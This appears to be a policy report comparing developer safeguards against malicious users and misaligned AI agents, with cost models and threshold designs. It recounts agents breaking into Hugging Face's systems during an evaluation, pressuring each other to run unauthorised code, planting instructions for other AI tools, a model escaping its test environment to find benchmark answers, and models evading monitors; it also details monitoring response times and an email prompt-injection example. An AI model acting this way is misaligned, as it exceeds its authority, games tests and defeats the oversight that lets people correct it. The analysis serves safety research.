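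Both sides can be right about July, because OpenAI's agents were willing to attack and OpenAI was running them without the monitoring that might have caught them. The two sides differ more about the future. The case for relying on control gets weaker if models learn to evade monitors faster than the monitors improve, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results in some monitoring tests are a small sign in that direction. The alignment case gets weaker if agents behave this way only under rare conditions. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and the influence of other agents. AISI's findings count somewhat against this, since some of its agents overstepped even when they had the information to solve the challenge as intended.

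### Cases that involve both actors, or neither

The July agents are hard to classify because they overstepped while pursuing an assigned task. There was no malicious user, so misuse does not fit. Whether the agents were misaligned depends on how one describes their aim. If they aimed to pass the test, OpenAI shared that aim and only their method was unauthorised, but if they aimed to get a passing score by any route, nobody had intended that.

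The second description fits the Hugging Face case better. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others cheat. Many of the agents had recognised that they were exceeding their task, so this was not simply a mistake.

AISI's case is less clear. The institute had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, its action was closer to a mistake, though the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way.

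A person might also release an agent intending that nobody control it. The attack on the French websites is the nearest real case, but Google did not report that the hackers had given up the ability to stop their system. If a hacker started a similar system on other people's computers and then destroyed the only means of sending it orders, the release would be misuse, and the result would be loss of control because nobody could direct the system or shut it down. This could happen without a misaligned model, since the model might be doing exactly what the hacker asked.

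In that case, the actor who matters most changes from the hacker to the agent once the agent is running. A refusal or a closed account might stop the hacker before then, but afterwards the agent would keep running even if the police arrested the hacker. OpenAI expects malicious people to deliberately use groups of agents like the ones in July, so this combination may soon occur.

In the third mixed case, an outsider hijacks an agent. Agents read web pages, messages and code, any of which can contain planted instructions. Suppose a company's agent is summarising customer emails, and one email tells it to send the customer list to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the stranger has used a model for a malicious purpose, which is misuse. The agent has also pursued an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended, so it also fits the definition of a misaligned model. Banning the account would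 punish the company whose data was taken.

One way to tell the two apart is that, without the planted text, the hijacked agent would go back to summarising emails, whereas a model with its own unintended aim would still have that aim.

Even this test assumes that the outsider is a person, but in both July cases agents tried to influence other agents. AISI found that one agent had planted instructions for AI tools belonging to other companies and people to pick up. At OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. An investigator who examined only the agent that ran the code might find that it had objected at first, then followed what it took to be an authorised instruction.

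## Which safeguards work against a malicious user, a misaligned model, or both

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know whether a user or the model will set an incident in motion. An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework separately lists safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security measures. Google makes a simpler division in version 3.1 of its framework. Its security measures protect a model's weights from theft and tampering, and its "deployment mitigations" restrain a model while people are using it. Google considers security generally helpful against both misuse and misalignment. The deployment measures differ because the two risks can cause severe harm in different kinds of deployment.

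OpenAI ties each safeguard to a claim it would support. For instance, a developer might use identity checks to support the claim that nobody with access to a model will misuse it. Even if true, that claim doesn't cover what the model might do by itself. Most safeguards have a similar gap because they assume a particular adversary.

### Refusals, misuse detection and identity checks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, assuming that the harmful aim comes from a user and that the model will behave as the developer intends. If a fraudster asks for scam messages, the model declines. But a misaligned model that tries to copy itself on its own initiative has received no request to refuse. Refusal training may still obstruct it indirectly. OpenAI notes that some measures against misuse also limit a misaligned model's use of its own or another model's capabilities. For example, a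 misaligned agent that asked a second model to write attack code might get the same refusal as a criminal.

The strength of this training varies widely between models. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped, without objecting, with hacking operations and exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). OpenAI, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to talk into harmful tasks than its predecessor.

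Tests can overstate how well refusals work. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on a model after adding safeguards, but it dropped this approach as flawed in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, explains that safeguards usually work against someone who simply asks for dangerous help, but not against a user who works to get around them. OpenAI now suggests having experts attack the safeguards and recording how much effort it takes to defeat them.

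Misuse detection is meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Separate models screen users' requests, the answers they receive and their patterns of use over time. They block some requests automatically and pass others to human reviewers, to stop a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. This is much better suited to the fraudster's operation than to a single, very damaging request, because hundreds of copies of the model sending scam messages produce a lot of traffic to notice.

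According to the same critique, misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own computers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is harder to accept now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened simulated network in about 15 hours without human help. If safeguards failed, one customer might complete a serious attack before any pattern of smaller ones appeared.

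A filter on requests may miss a misaligned model because the user's request is innocent. For example, an engineer might ask for a long series of software tests, and the model might then rent machines for its own purposes. A filter that also screens the model's output has a better chance of catching such a model, because attack code looks much the same whether it serves a malicious user or a misaligned model.

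Identity checks and account bans depend on there being a person behind the account who would be set back by losing it. OpenAI wants its checks to stop banned users from returning with large numbers of new accounts, and it proposes to test this by having experts try to create them undetected. It may also reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for customers it trusts.

Verifying customers' identities doesn't show a developer whether its model is safe, since an honest, verified customer could be using a misaligned model. If such a model ever leaves its developer's systems, the identity checks most likely to obstruct it are those of banks and cloud providers.

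### Alignment training, limited affordances and monitoring

Developers use alignment training on the assumption that the danger lies in the model's own aims and that further training can correct them. OpenAI distinguishes between value alignment, where a model avoids harmful actions in unfamiliar situations even without instructions, and instruction alignment, where a model reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm. A developer might try to show either one.

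A model with good values might decline to help a fraudster, but a model that simply obeyed its user would help. Instruction alignment therefore protects against a malicious user only if the developer's instructions take priority over the user's and cover the harm in question. OpenAI lists training models to follow this order of priority as a possible safeguard.

OpenAI's proposed evidence for alignment includes attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, reports from users and the record of earlier models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this evidence is weak for a scheming model, which could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. It also notes that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how strong the evidence must be.

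In August 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. These changes let OpenAI find problems earlier, but they only partly answer the objection, because a behaviour too rare to appear in a final test could also be too rare to appear in a small training run.

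Limits on affordances work differently, because a developer can impose them without knowing the model's goals. The developer can withhold internet access, passwords, files or tools, or prevent an agent from keeping information between jobs. A model without internet access can't rent a server for any purpose. The same limit helps if an outsider hijacks the agent, a case that OpenAI's list of safeguards against misaligned models also covers.

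Limits on affordances work against a malicious customer only where the developer controls the tools. The refund chatbot can't scan a company's network for anyone, because the shop never gave it the tools to do so. But many customers connect a model to their own software, and a criminal who does this can give the model whatever tools they need.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems to prevent a single compromised part from giving an agent unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and in August a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold until they met the new standard.

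Developers monitor a model's actions to notice harmful behaviour early enough for people to stop or reverse it. They assume that an agent may do harm whatever its user asked for, so they examine what it does as well as what the user requested. Monitoring therefore also helps against hijacked agents and dishonest employees, provided the work happens on computers the developer watches.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore have up to about an hour before staff pause it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the hardened simulated network took more than five hours, so a pause within an hour could have stopped most of it if the system had recognised the attack near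 the start.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI. OpenAI has stronger evidence for this figure than for the benefit of monitoring, because it estimated only after the Hugging Face attack that the system would have given early warning.

OpenAI's list for misaligned models also includes the inability argument, as a claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. A developer can support this claim only with capability tests, not with safeguards. The list for malicious users doesn't include the claim, presumably because a person can direct a model that can't work alone.

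### Protecting the weights

Weight security comes closest to working against both misuse and misalignment, because a locked system keeps the weights in place whether a person or a model is trying to move them. Google justifies it as a defense against misuse by noting that someone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Google adds that the same measures guard against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the system.

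The overlap isn't complete. Google's enhanced version of RAND's second security level may include background checks on staff with sensitive access and dedicated teams that look for insider threats. These can deter or expose a dishonest employee but are irrelevant to a model. An internal agent may also start with permissions that an outside thief would have to steal. Google accepts that RAND's scale was not designed for the risks of AI research and misalignment, but uses it as the best reference available.

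Google recommends the enhanced second level for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research. It recommends level 4 because unrestricted access to such a model could let either a person or AI systems with enough computing power quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

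Weight security does nothing about misuse through an ordinary account or sabotage inside the company, because neither involves moving the weights.

Outsiders also have little evidence of how well security works. Google tests its systems with simulated break-ins and improves them in response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's level of security is impossible to evaluate because its list consists mostly of general principles, such as giving each person only the access they need. It suggests that OpenAI instead name particular attacks that skilled testers had tried without success.

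### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to make the model less able to do the harm. OpenAI lists removing dangerous knowledge from training as a safeguard against malicious users, but it also works against a misaligned model, because a model that never learned to write exploits can't write them for a criminal or for its own purposes.

Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which it released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

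The company then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received a program's source code, a working copy and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let it run any code. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts.

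This is unusually good evidence because the comparison isolates the effect of removing the data. The effect was small: failures doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but the released model still solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training therefore raised the model's hacking ability far more than removing the data lowered it.

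A patient attacker could close this gap by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would solve about 94 per cent of the tasks in five attempts, more than the uncut version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but an attacker who runs the model privately can make as many as they can pay for.

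Moonshot was trying to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It measured DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash at 85.7 per cent on the same test. The cuts moved Kimi from above that score to below it, so they served this narrower purpose. Moonshot also argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. Maier calls the argument serious but notes that outsiders cannot check a comparison based on an internal test.

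The result also shows why this method is hard to apply to autonomy. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, so removing the material specifically about security left most of the ability in place. Autonomy is even more general, and no separate collection of documents teaches a model to keep a long job going and recover from errors. Customers also pay for that ability. Moonshot cut hacking knowledge from K3.1 Pro while making the model more capable on long tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 61.2 per cent on the company's own test of long programming projects, up from 55.95 per cent for K3.

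For a model whose weights only the developer holds, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Assumed adversary | Effect on a malicious user | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A user who asks for harmful help | Works until the user finds a way round it | Little, unless the model needs another model's help |
| Misuse detection | A user whose requests or traffic look harmful | Better against large operations than single requests | Partial, if it also screens the model's output |
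| Identity checks and account bans | A person behind an account | Makes it harder to start, and to start again after a ban | Almost none at the developer; checks by banks and cloud providers may obstruct a model that escapes |
| Alignment training | A model with unintended aims | Good values help, but obedience to the user does not | Removes the cause if it works, which is hard to verify |
| Limits on affordances | A misaligned or hijacked agent | Works only where the developer controls the tools | Works whatever the model's aims are |
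| Monitoring of actions | An agent that may do harm whatever its user asked for | Works only on computers the developer watches | Gives people time to intervene |
| Weight security | A thief, a dishonest employee or the model itself | Prevents theft but not misuse through an account | Prevents escape but not sabotage from inside |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Nobody in particular | Lowers ability in one field | Lowers ability in one field |

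### What remains possible once the weights are public

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro's weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face and run the model on their own servers. These users don't need a Moonshot account, so the company can't check their identity, screen their requests or ban them. They also decide which tools the model has and whether anyone monitors it. Security measures can no longer keep the weights secret, and Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

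The effects of refusal and alignment training stay in the weights, but the new owner can undo them by retraining the model. People already publish altered copies of open-weight models that refuse almost nothing. Removing dangerous knowledge probably lasts longer, because the owner would have to restore an ability rather than suppress a refusal, and that takes suitable data, computing power and skill. A criminal organisation or a state might have all three.

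If a model has weak refusals and public weights, its limited ability may be the main barrier to serious misuse. Kimi K3 was close to this position. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in the joint British and American tests, the model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a weakly defended company, in one of ten attempts after testers gave it access to the network. Kimi K3's successor scored much higher on exploit writing, which suggests that this protection is shrinking, though writing an exploit is only one part of a long attack.

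Hardware remains an obstacle for some users. At one byte each, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, more than a hundred times the memory of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Many users will therefore pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company could check identities, monitor use and close accounts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosting companies, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would restore some safeguards against misuse, but not against a criminal with enough private hardware to run the model.

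Public weights also change who has to deal with misalignment. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for getting out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who downloads a model with this tendency has to provide the limits and monitoring that its developer would otherwise provide. A small business may not know it needs them, and no single company would see a pattern of misbehaviour across thousands of private installations.

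Both OpenAI and Google consider other companies' models when they decide how much protection their own models need. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It would have to judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few protections. It also allows a model's weights to be released openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

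This reasoning makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. A fraudster who can download a capable model gains little from access to another one, but an agent with privileged access to Google's systems is just as dangerous to Google even though Moonshot has published a similar model. Google's framework reflects this difference. It lists the availability of other models among the factors for judging deployment measures against misuse, while the corresponding list for AI research and misalignment omits that factor and includes the model's propensities instead.

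### Where each set applies

Google requires deployment measures against misuse only when it releases a model externally. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires deployment measures for high-risk internal use. The requirements differ because outside criminals have no access to a model that Google uses only internally, and Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff in the fields it tracks. A misaligned model, however, can act wherever Google uses it.

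OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2025. Once a model reaches High cyber capability, OpenAI requires both misuse safeguards before external deployment and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment. It requires security measures earlier, while the model is still in development.

A released model needs safeguards against both malicious users and misalignment. Customers give agents access to their own files and accounts, so a misaligned model could do harm in a customer's systems even if no user is malicious. Google therefore adds measures against large-scale misuse to its list of safeguards for AI research and misalignment.

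The companies now differ over models in training. Google doesn't require either set of deployment measures for further development, although it may apply some of them earlier. Developers increasingly train models on tasks where the models use tools and run code, so a model can already have some affordances during training. Google's policy would be reasonable if a model in training could only produce text for researchers to read.

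Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI says it is still working towards that goal.

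By November, OpenAI had organised its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out containment for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment. The company has to plan for a misaligned model at every stage, but for malicious customers only at external deployment.

### How the two sets can hinder each other

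Testers have to turn off or reduce the safeguards that make a model refuse to find out how much a criminal could do with it. OpenAI was doing this in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a test designed to measure misuse had increased the exposure to loss of control.

This conflict is avoidable. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires the model to comply with requests, so testers can turn off refusals and misuse filters while still strictly limiting its access and closely monitoring its actions. They should probably make the limits and monitoring stricter than usual, because refusals will no longer stop the model from taking some harmful actions.

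Deciding how obedient a model should be is harder. A developer wants a model that accepts correction and stops when told to, so that people keep control of it, but that also sometimes refuses its user's requests, to prevent misuse. Giving the developer's instructions priority over the user's resolves most ordinary cases, but it fails if someone steals the weights and writes the highest-priority instructions themselves. A model that refused on its own judgement might resist the thief for longer, but it could also resist its developer when the developer was right.

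Removing hacking knowledge from a model makes it worse at defence, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Moonshot makes the related argument that open weights help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. A developer could remove hacking knowledge from the version it releases and keep a more capable version for its own defenders. Malicious users would then have access only to the weaker model, but the stronger one would work inside the company, where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

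Trusted access raises the same problem outside the company. If a developer gives only vetted security firms a model with fewer refusals, criminals are less likely to get that version. But the vetting covers the firms' staff, not the model, which has more freedom to attack computer systems than the version sold to everyone else. The developer therefore has good reason to monitor the model's actions more closely at these firms than at other customers.

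## Whether one threshold can trigger both sets of safeguards

Because the two sets of safeguards apply at different stages and sometimes hinder each other, a developer might prefer a separate threshold for each. The case for a single autonomy threshold rests on five premises:

1. Misuse and loss of control both require a certain level of autonomy.
2. A model below that level can cause neither harm, whoever directs it.
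3. One test can detect the level for both.
4. The right time to apply both sets of safeguards is when a model reaches the level.
5. Applying either set too early costs little.

If all five were true, a second threshold would add work without adding safety. Each is partly true, and the choice between designs depends mostly on how true the last two are.

### Needing autonomy, and lacking it

Some misuse and sabotage take almost no autonomy. A model might only need to give one dangerous answer or make one destructive change to a company's code. Supporters of a single threshold can reply that other measures should handle these cases. That reply is stronger for misuse, which has thresholds for particular fields, than for sabotage, where a threshold low enough to cover these cases would apply to nearly every model.

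When a harm involves long operations, the two actors' needs overlap. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives two reasons for concern about a model with "High" hacking ability. Criminals could use it to carry out far more attacks, and if the model also had long-range autonomy and could bypass the limits OpenAI places on it, OpenAI might lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. A model can reach the "High" threshold by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, which requires some autonomy.

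The second premise is the inability argument, which Google has made into a rule by accepting the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability levels. OpenAI relied on the same reasoning until 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy, even without safeguards. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If a harm requires an autonomy of 40 and a model has 35, neither a fraudster nor the model can cause it.

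It is hard to know that the model has only 35, because a test shows the minimum a model can do, and the inability argument needs an estimate of the maximum. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests estimating the maximum by adding a safety margin for what better testing might reveal, and faults OpenAI for not mentioning such a margin.

OpenAI made this kind of mistake before the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring the model responsible, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to underestimating what the model could do. The agents also worked as a group, so testing one alone might have understated what they could do together.

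A developer can reduce this danger by tightening safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, instead of waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter safeguards on 7 August because the company could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for hacking. Twenty-five days later, the company announced that it believed Astra had reached that level. Under this standard, a developer will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless.

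### One test for two actors

Some tests provide evidence about both misuse and loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. The model could run up to 64 helper agents. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. It took 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

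Since nobody contributed any judgement after the initial instructions, a misaligned model could in principle do the same work. A skilled criminal could probably get more from the model by steering it away from dead ends, as human researchers usually do.

Other tests are relevant mainly to one actor. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally. Astra solved 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. These results are more informative about what a misaligned model could do inside OpenAI than about what a fraudster could do with an ordinary account.

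A developer can combine all of these tests into one rating, but then a single misjudgement affects both sets of safeguards. Suppose a model is dangerous in both ways, and any assessment has a 10 per cent chance of missing the danger. With a single threshold, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of applying neither set. With two independent assessments, the chance of applying neither falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of omitting at least one rises to 19 per cent.

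Using one threshold instead of two makes errors less common but more serious. In practice, two separate assessments would not be fully independent, because the same testers would probably use the same tools for both, and a model that sandbagged on one might also sandbag on the other.

### When each set is due

Even if misuse and loss of control require the same level of autonomy, the safeguards against loss of control are needed earlier, because a misaligned model can act before release, while an outside fraudster usually has no access to the model until then.

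Google fully assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before first deploying it externally, and makes lighter checks on versions of the model during development. A model could therefore cross an autonomy threshold and work inside the company for some time before the full assessment. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring in July 2026. It had concentrated on internal deployments and major reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and acknowledges that it did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools.

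A single threshold can still work despite this objection if crossing it means that both sets of safeguards are necessary, and the model's stage of development determines when each set starts. But the developer has to test early enough to start each set on time.

The invented autonomy scale from earlier in the report shows how early the alarm must come. A large scam operation required an autonomy of 40. Suppose models gain 5 points a month and the company tests every three months. A model could then gain 15 points between tests, so the company needs an alarm at 25 to be sure of catching the model by 40. Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, and a similar delay would lower the alarm by about 5 more points, to 20.

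### What early safeguards cost

OpenAI's experience with Astra is evidence that early safeguards can be burdensome. Besides using computing power for monitoring, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it secured its research systems. OpenAI also warns that Astra's monitors may stop legitimate work, including some long-running agent tasks, which would limit the autonomy that customers are paying for.

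Misuse safeguards can obstruct honest users even more. Security staff often write a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the settings of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Safeguards for biology had a much smaller effect. According to OpenAI, refusals of harmless biology requests rose from about 1.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2 per cent with Astra.

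The best reply is that applying safeguards too late can do far more harm than applying them too early. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already in its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, it could have avoided the attack by applying those safeguards at an earlier stage, when it had not thought them necessary.

How early or late each set of safeguards arrives depends on where the threshold is. On the invented scale, sabotage of safety work required an autonomy of 30, the scam operation 40 and escape 60. The timings below assume a gain of 5 points a month.

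| Threshold | Misuse safeguards against the scam operation | Control measures against escape | Control measures against sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 months early | 6 months early | On time |
| 40 | On time | 4 months early | 2 months late |
| 60 | 4 months late | On time | 6 months late |

To compare the costs, suppose a company spends 100 units a month running its models. Control measures cost 20 units a month, in line with OpenAI's estimate for monitoring, and misuse safeguards cost 10. The company thinks its model has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, in which case sabotage would cost it 500 units a month. Its expected loss from sabotage is therefore 25 units a month. Assume for now that the safeguards work perfectly.

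Moving the threshold from 40 to 30 would bring both sets of safeguards forward by two months. This would cost 60 units and prevent an expected loss of 50, so the company would be better off leaving the threshold at 40. But if it could bring forward only the control measures, it would spend 40 units to prevent the same loss. Under these assumptions, tying both sets to the same moment leads the company to accept two months of avoidable risk.

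A threshold of 60 is worse than one of 40. Delaying both sets of safeguards for four months would save the company 120 units, but it would add 100 units in expected losses from sabotage and allow four months of scams. If misuse safeguards are worth the 10 units a month they cost, those scams would add at least 40 units in losses, bringing the total to at least 140.

These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If control measures prevented only half the sabotage, their benefit would be 12.5 units a month, less than their cost. But a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing 100,000 units would add 100 units a month to the expected loss, and a threshold of 30 would then be worthwhile even if it triggered both sets of safeguards. Developers worry about very large losses like this, and they have the least evidence about how likely those are.

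### One response or two

In the simplest design, a model that crosses the threshold gets a single package of safeguards, as under Anthropic's first policy in 2023. The package has to include measures against both misuse and loss of control, so some of them will have no purpose, such as customer identity checks for a model that has no customers.

A single response makes more sense if it works against both a human misuser and the model itself. If a company stops developing a model and locks it away, neither a fraudster nor the model can use its capabilities. This is also the most expensive response, so a company will want to reserve it for the highest levels of risk.

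The second design keeps one threshold but sets separate safeguards for each actor. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, introduced in 2025, is the clearest real example. A model crosses it if it removes existing limits on how many attacks people can carry out, either by automating whole attacks or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI then requires misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

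This avoids most of the waste, because each set of safeguards applies where its adversary can act. But in 2025 OpenAI used this design for only one of its three tracked categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity was the only category that clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment. High capability in biology and chemistry required security and misuse safeguards, while High capability in AI self-improvement required only security safeguards.

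The criticism is strongest for self-improvement. OpenAI introduced that category by saying that such capabilities could create new challenges for human control of AI. Yet under the 2025 text, a company with many agents as useful as mid-career research engineers would have had to protect the agents' weights better, but the text did not clearly require it to guard against the agents themselves. The critique tentatively suggests that internal use of such models should also have triggered misalignment safeguards.

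OpenAI partly addressed this in its research category for long-range autonomy, where it listed a report on misalignment safeguards. That report would have extended the second design to all three fields, but OpenAI called it only a potential response. According to the critique, the text was so unclear that even the cybersecurity requirement might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

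The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 exposed a different weakness. OpenAI had treated a model as High for cybersecurity since February, and it gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Having the right threshold did not lead OpenAI to monitor the evaluation where the attack began. If a rule requires misalignment safeguards only once a model is deployed internally at large scale, a company may overlook work it considers testing.

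### What the Critical rating triggered

A model can reach Critical, OpenAI's higher threshold for cybersecurity, in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In 2025 OpenAI said its main response to a Critical model, whether the concern was misuse or loss of control, would be to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

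When Astra appeared to have reached this level in August 2026, OpenAI paused the internal activities that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It attributes the two-week training pause to a different cause, the Hugging Face incident.

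Whether this was the promised halt depends on how one reads the 2025 text. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified its new safeguards as soon as it suspected a Critical rating, so work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had a Critical standard for judging those safeguards. OpenAI's August and September announcements list measures and test results but no such standard. When OpenAI cleared Astra for release, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase critics had found too vague for High models.

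The rating had clearer effects on the safeguards. OpenAI required protection against severe harm both from malicious people using Astra and from Astra taking unauthorised action. The measures in its system card and September announcement fall into three stages.

| Stage | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Encryption and tighter access to saved versions of the model, which also guard against escape | Isolation, and monitoring of all tool use, with staff on call to stop a job |
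| Internal use | The same security measures | An alignment evaluation before any use, then a period of restricted use |
| Public release | Stronger refusals, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, which can pause or end a task |

OpenAI's strongest evidence against misuse comes from tests of whether a model can be persuaded to give forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence on loss of control includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. That improvement would be cancelled out if each of Astra's misaligned actions could do twice as much damage.

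The most important change from the High threshold is that, with Astra, OpenAI extended misalignment safeguards from large-scale internal deployment to training, all internal tool use and most tool use by customers. OpenAI warns that the system covering customer use may miss misaligned behaviour or intervene only after some harm has occurred, and that in some products it can raise an alert but cannot pause the model. One rating therefore brought in both sets of safeguards at almost every stage, which comes closer to a shared trigger than the 2025 text did.

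GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, also has the Critical rating. OpenAI had written its internal-use rules for Astra models in general, so they presumably applied to this one. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

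The same report says OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. In August the company had allowed about an hour for raising and checking an alert, so nearly all the delay in stopping a misaligned model would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

### Separate thresholds for separate actors

The third design gives each risk its own threshold. OpenAI's legal framework, for instance, lists cybersecurity and loss of control as separate categories. Google sets one group of levels for misuse and another for AI research and misalignment.

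Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability triggered both sets of safeguards. Under Google's rules, a model that greatly assists high-impact cyberattacks reaches the cyber level, which calls only for security and misuse safeguards. Another level would have to trigger measures against misalignment.

Google's AI research levels might not have triggered safeguards against Astra's own aims. Astra fixed 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High self-improvement capability, and Google's research levels are also demanding. Google's level for stealth and situational awareness seems more likely to apply, because Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. A less stealthy model with the same hacking ability might reach only the cyber level, and Google's framework would then not specifically require Google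 to guard against the model's own aims.

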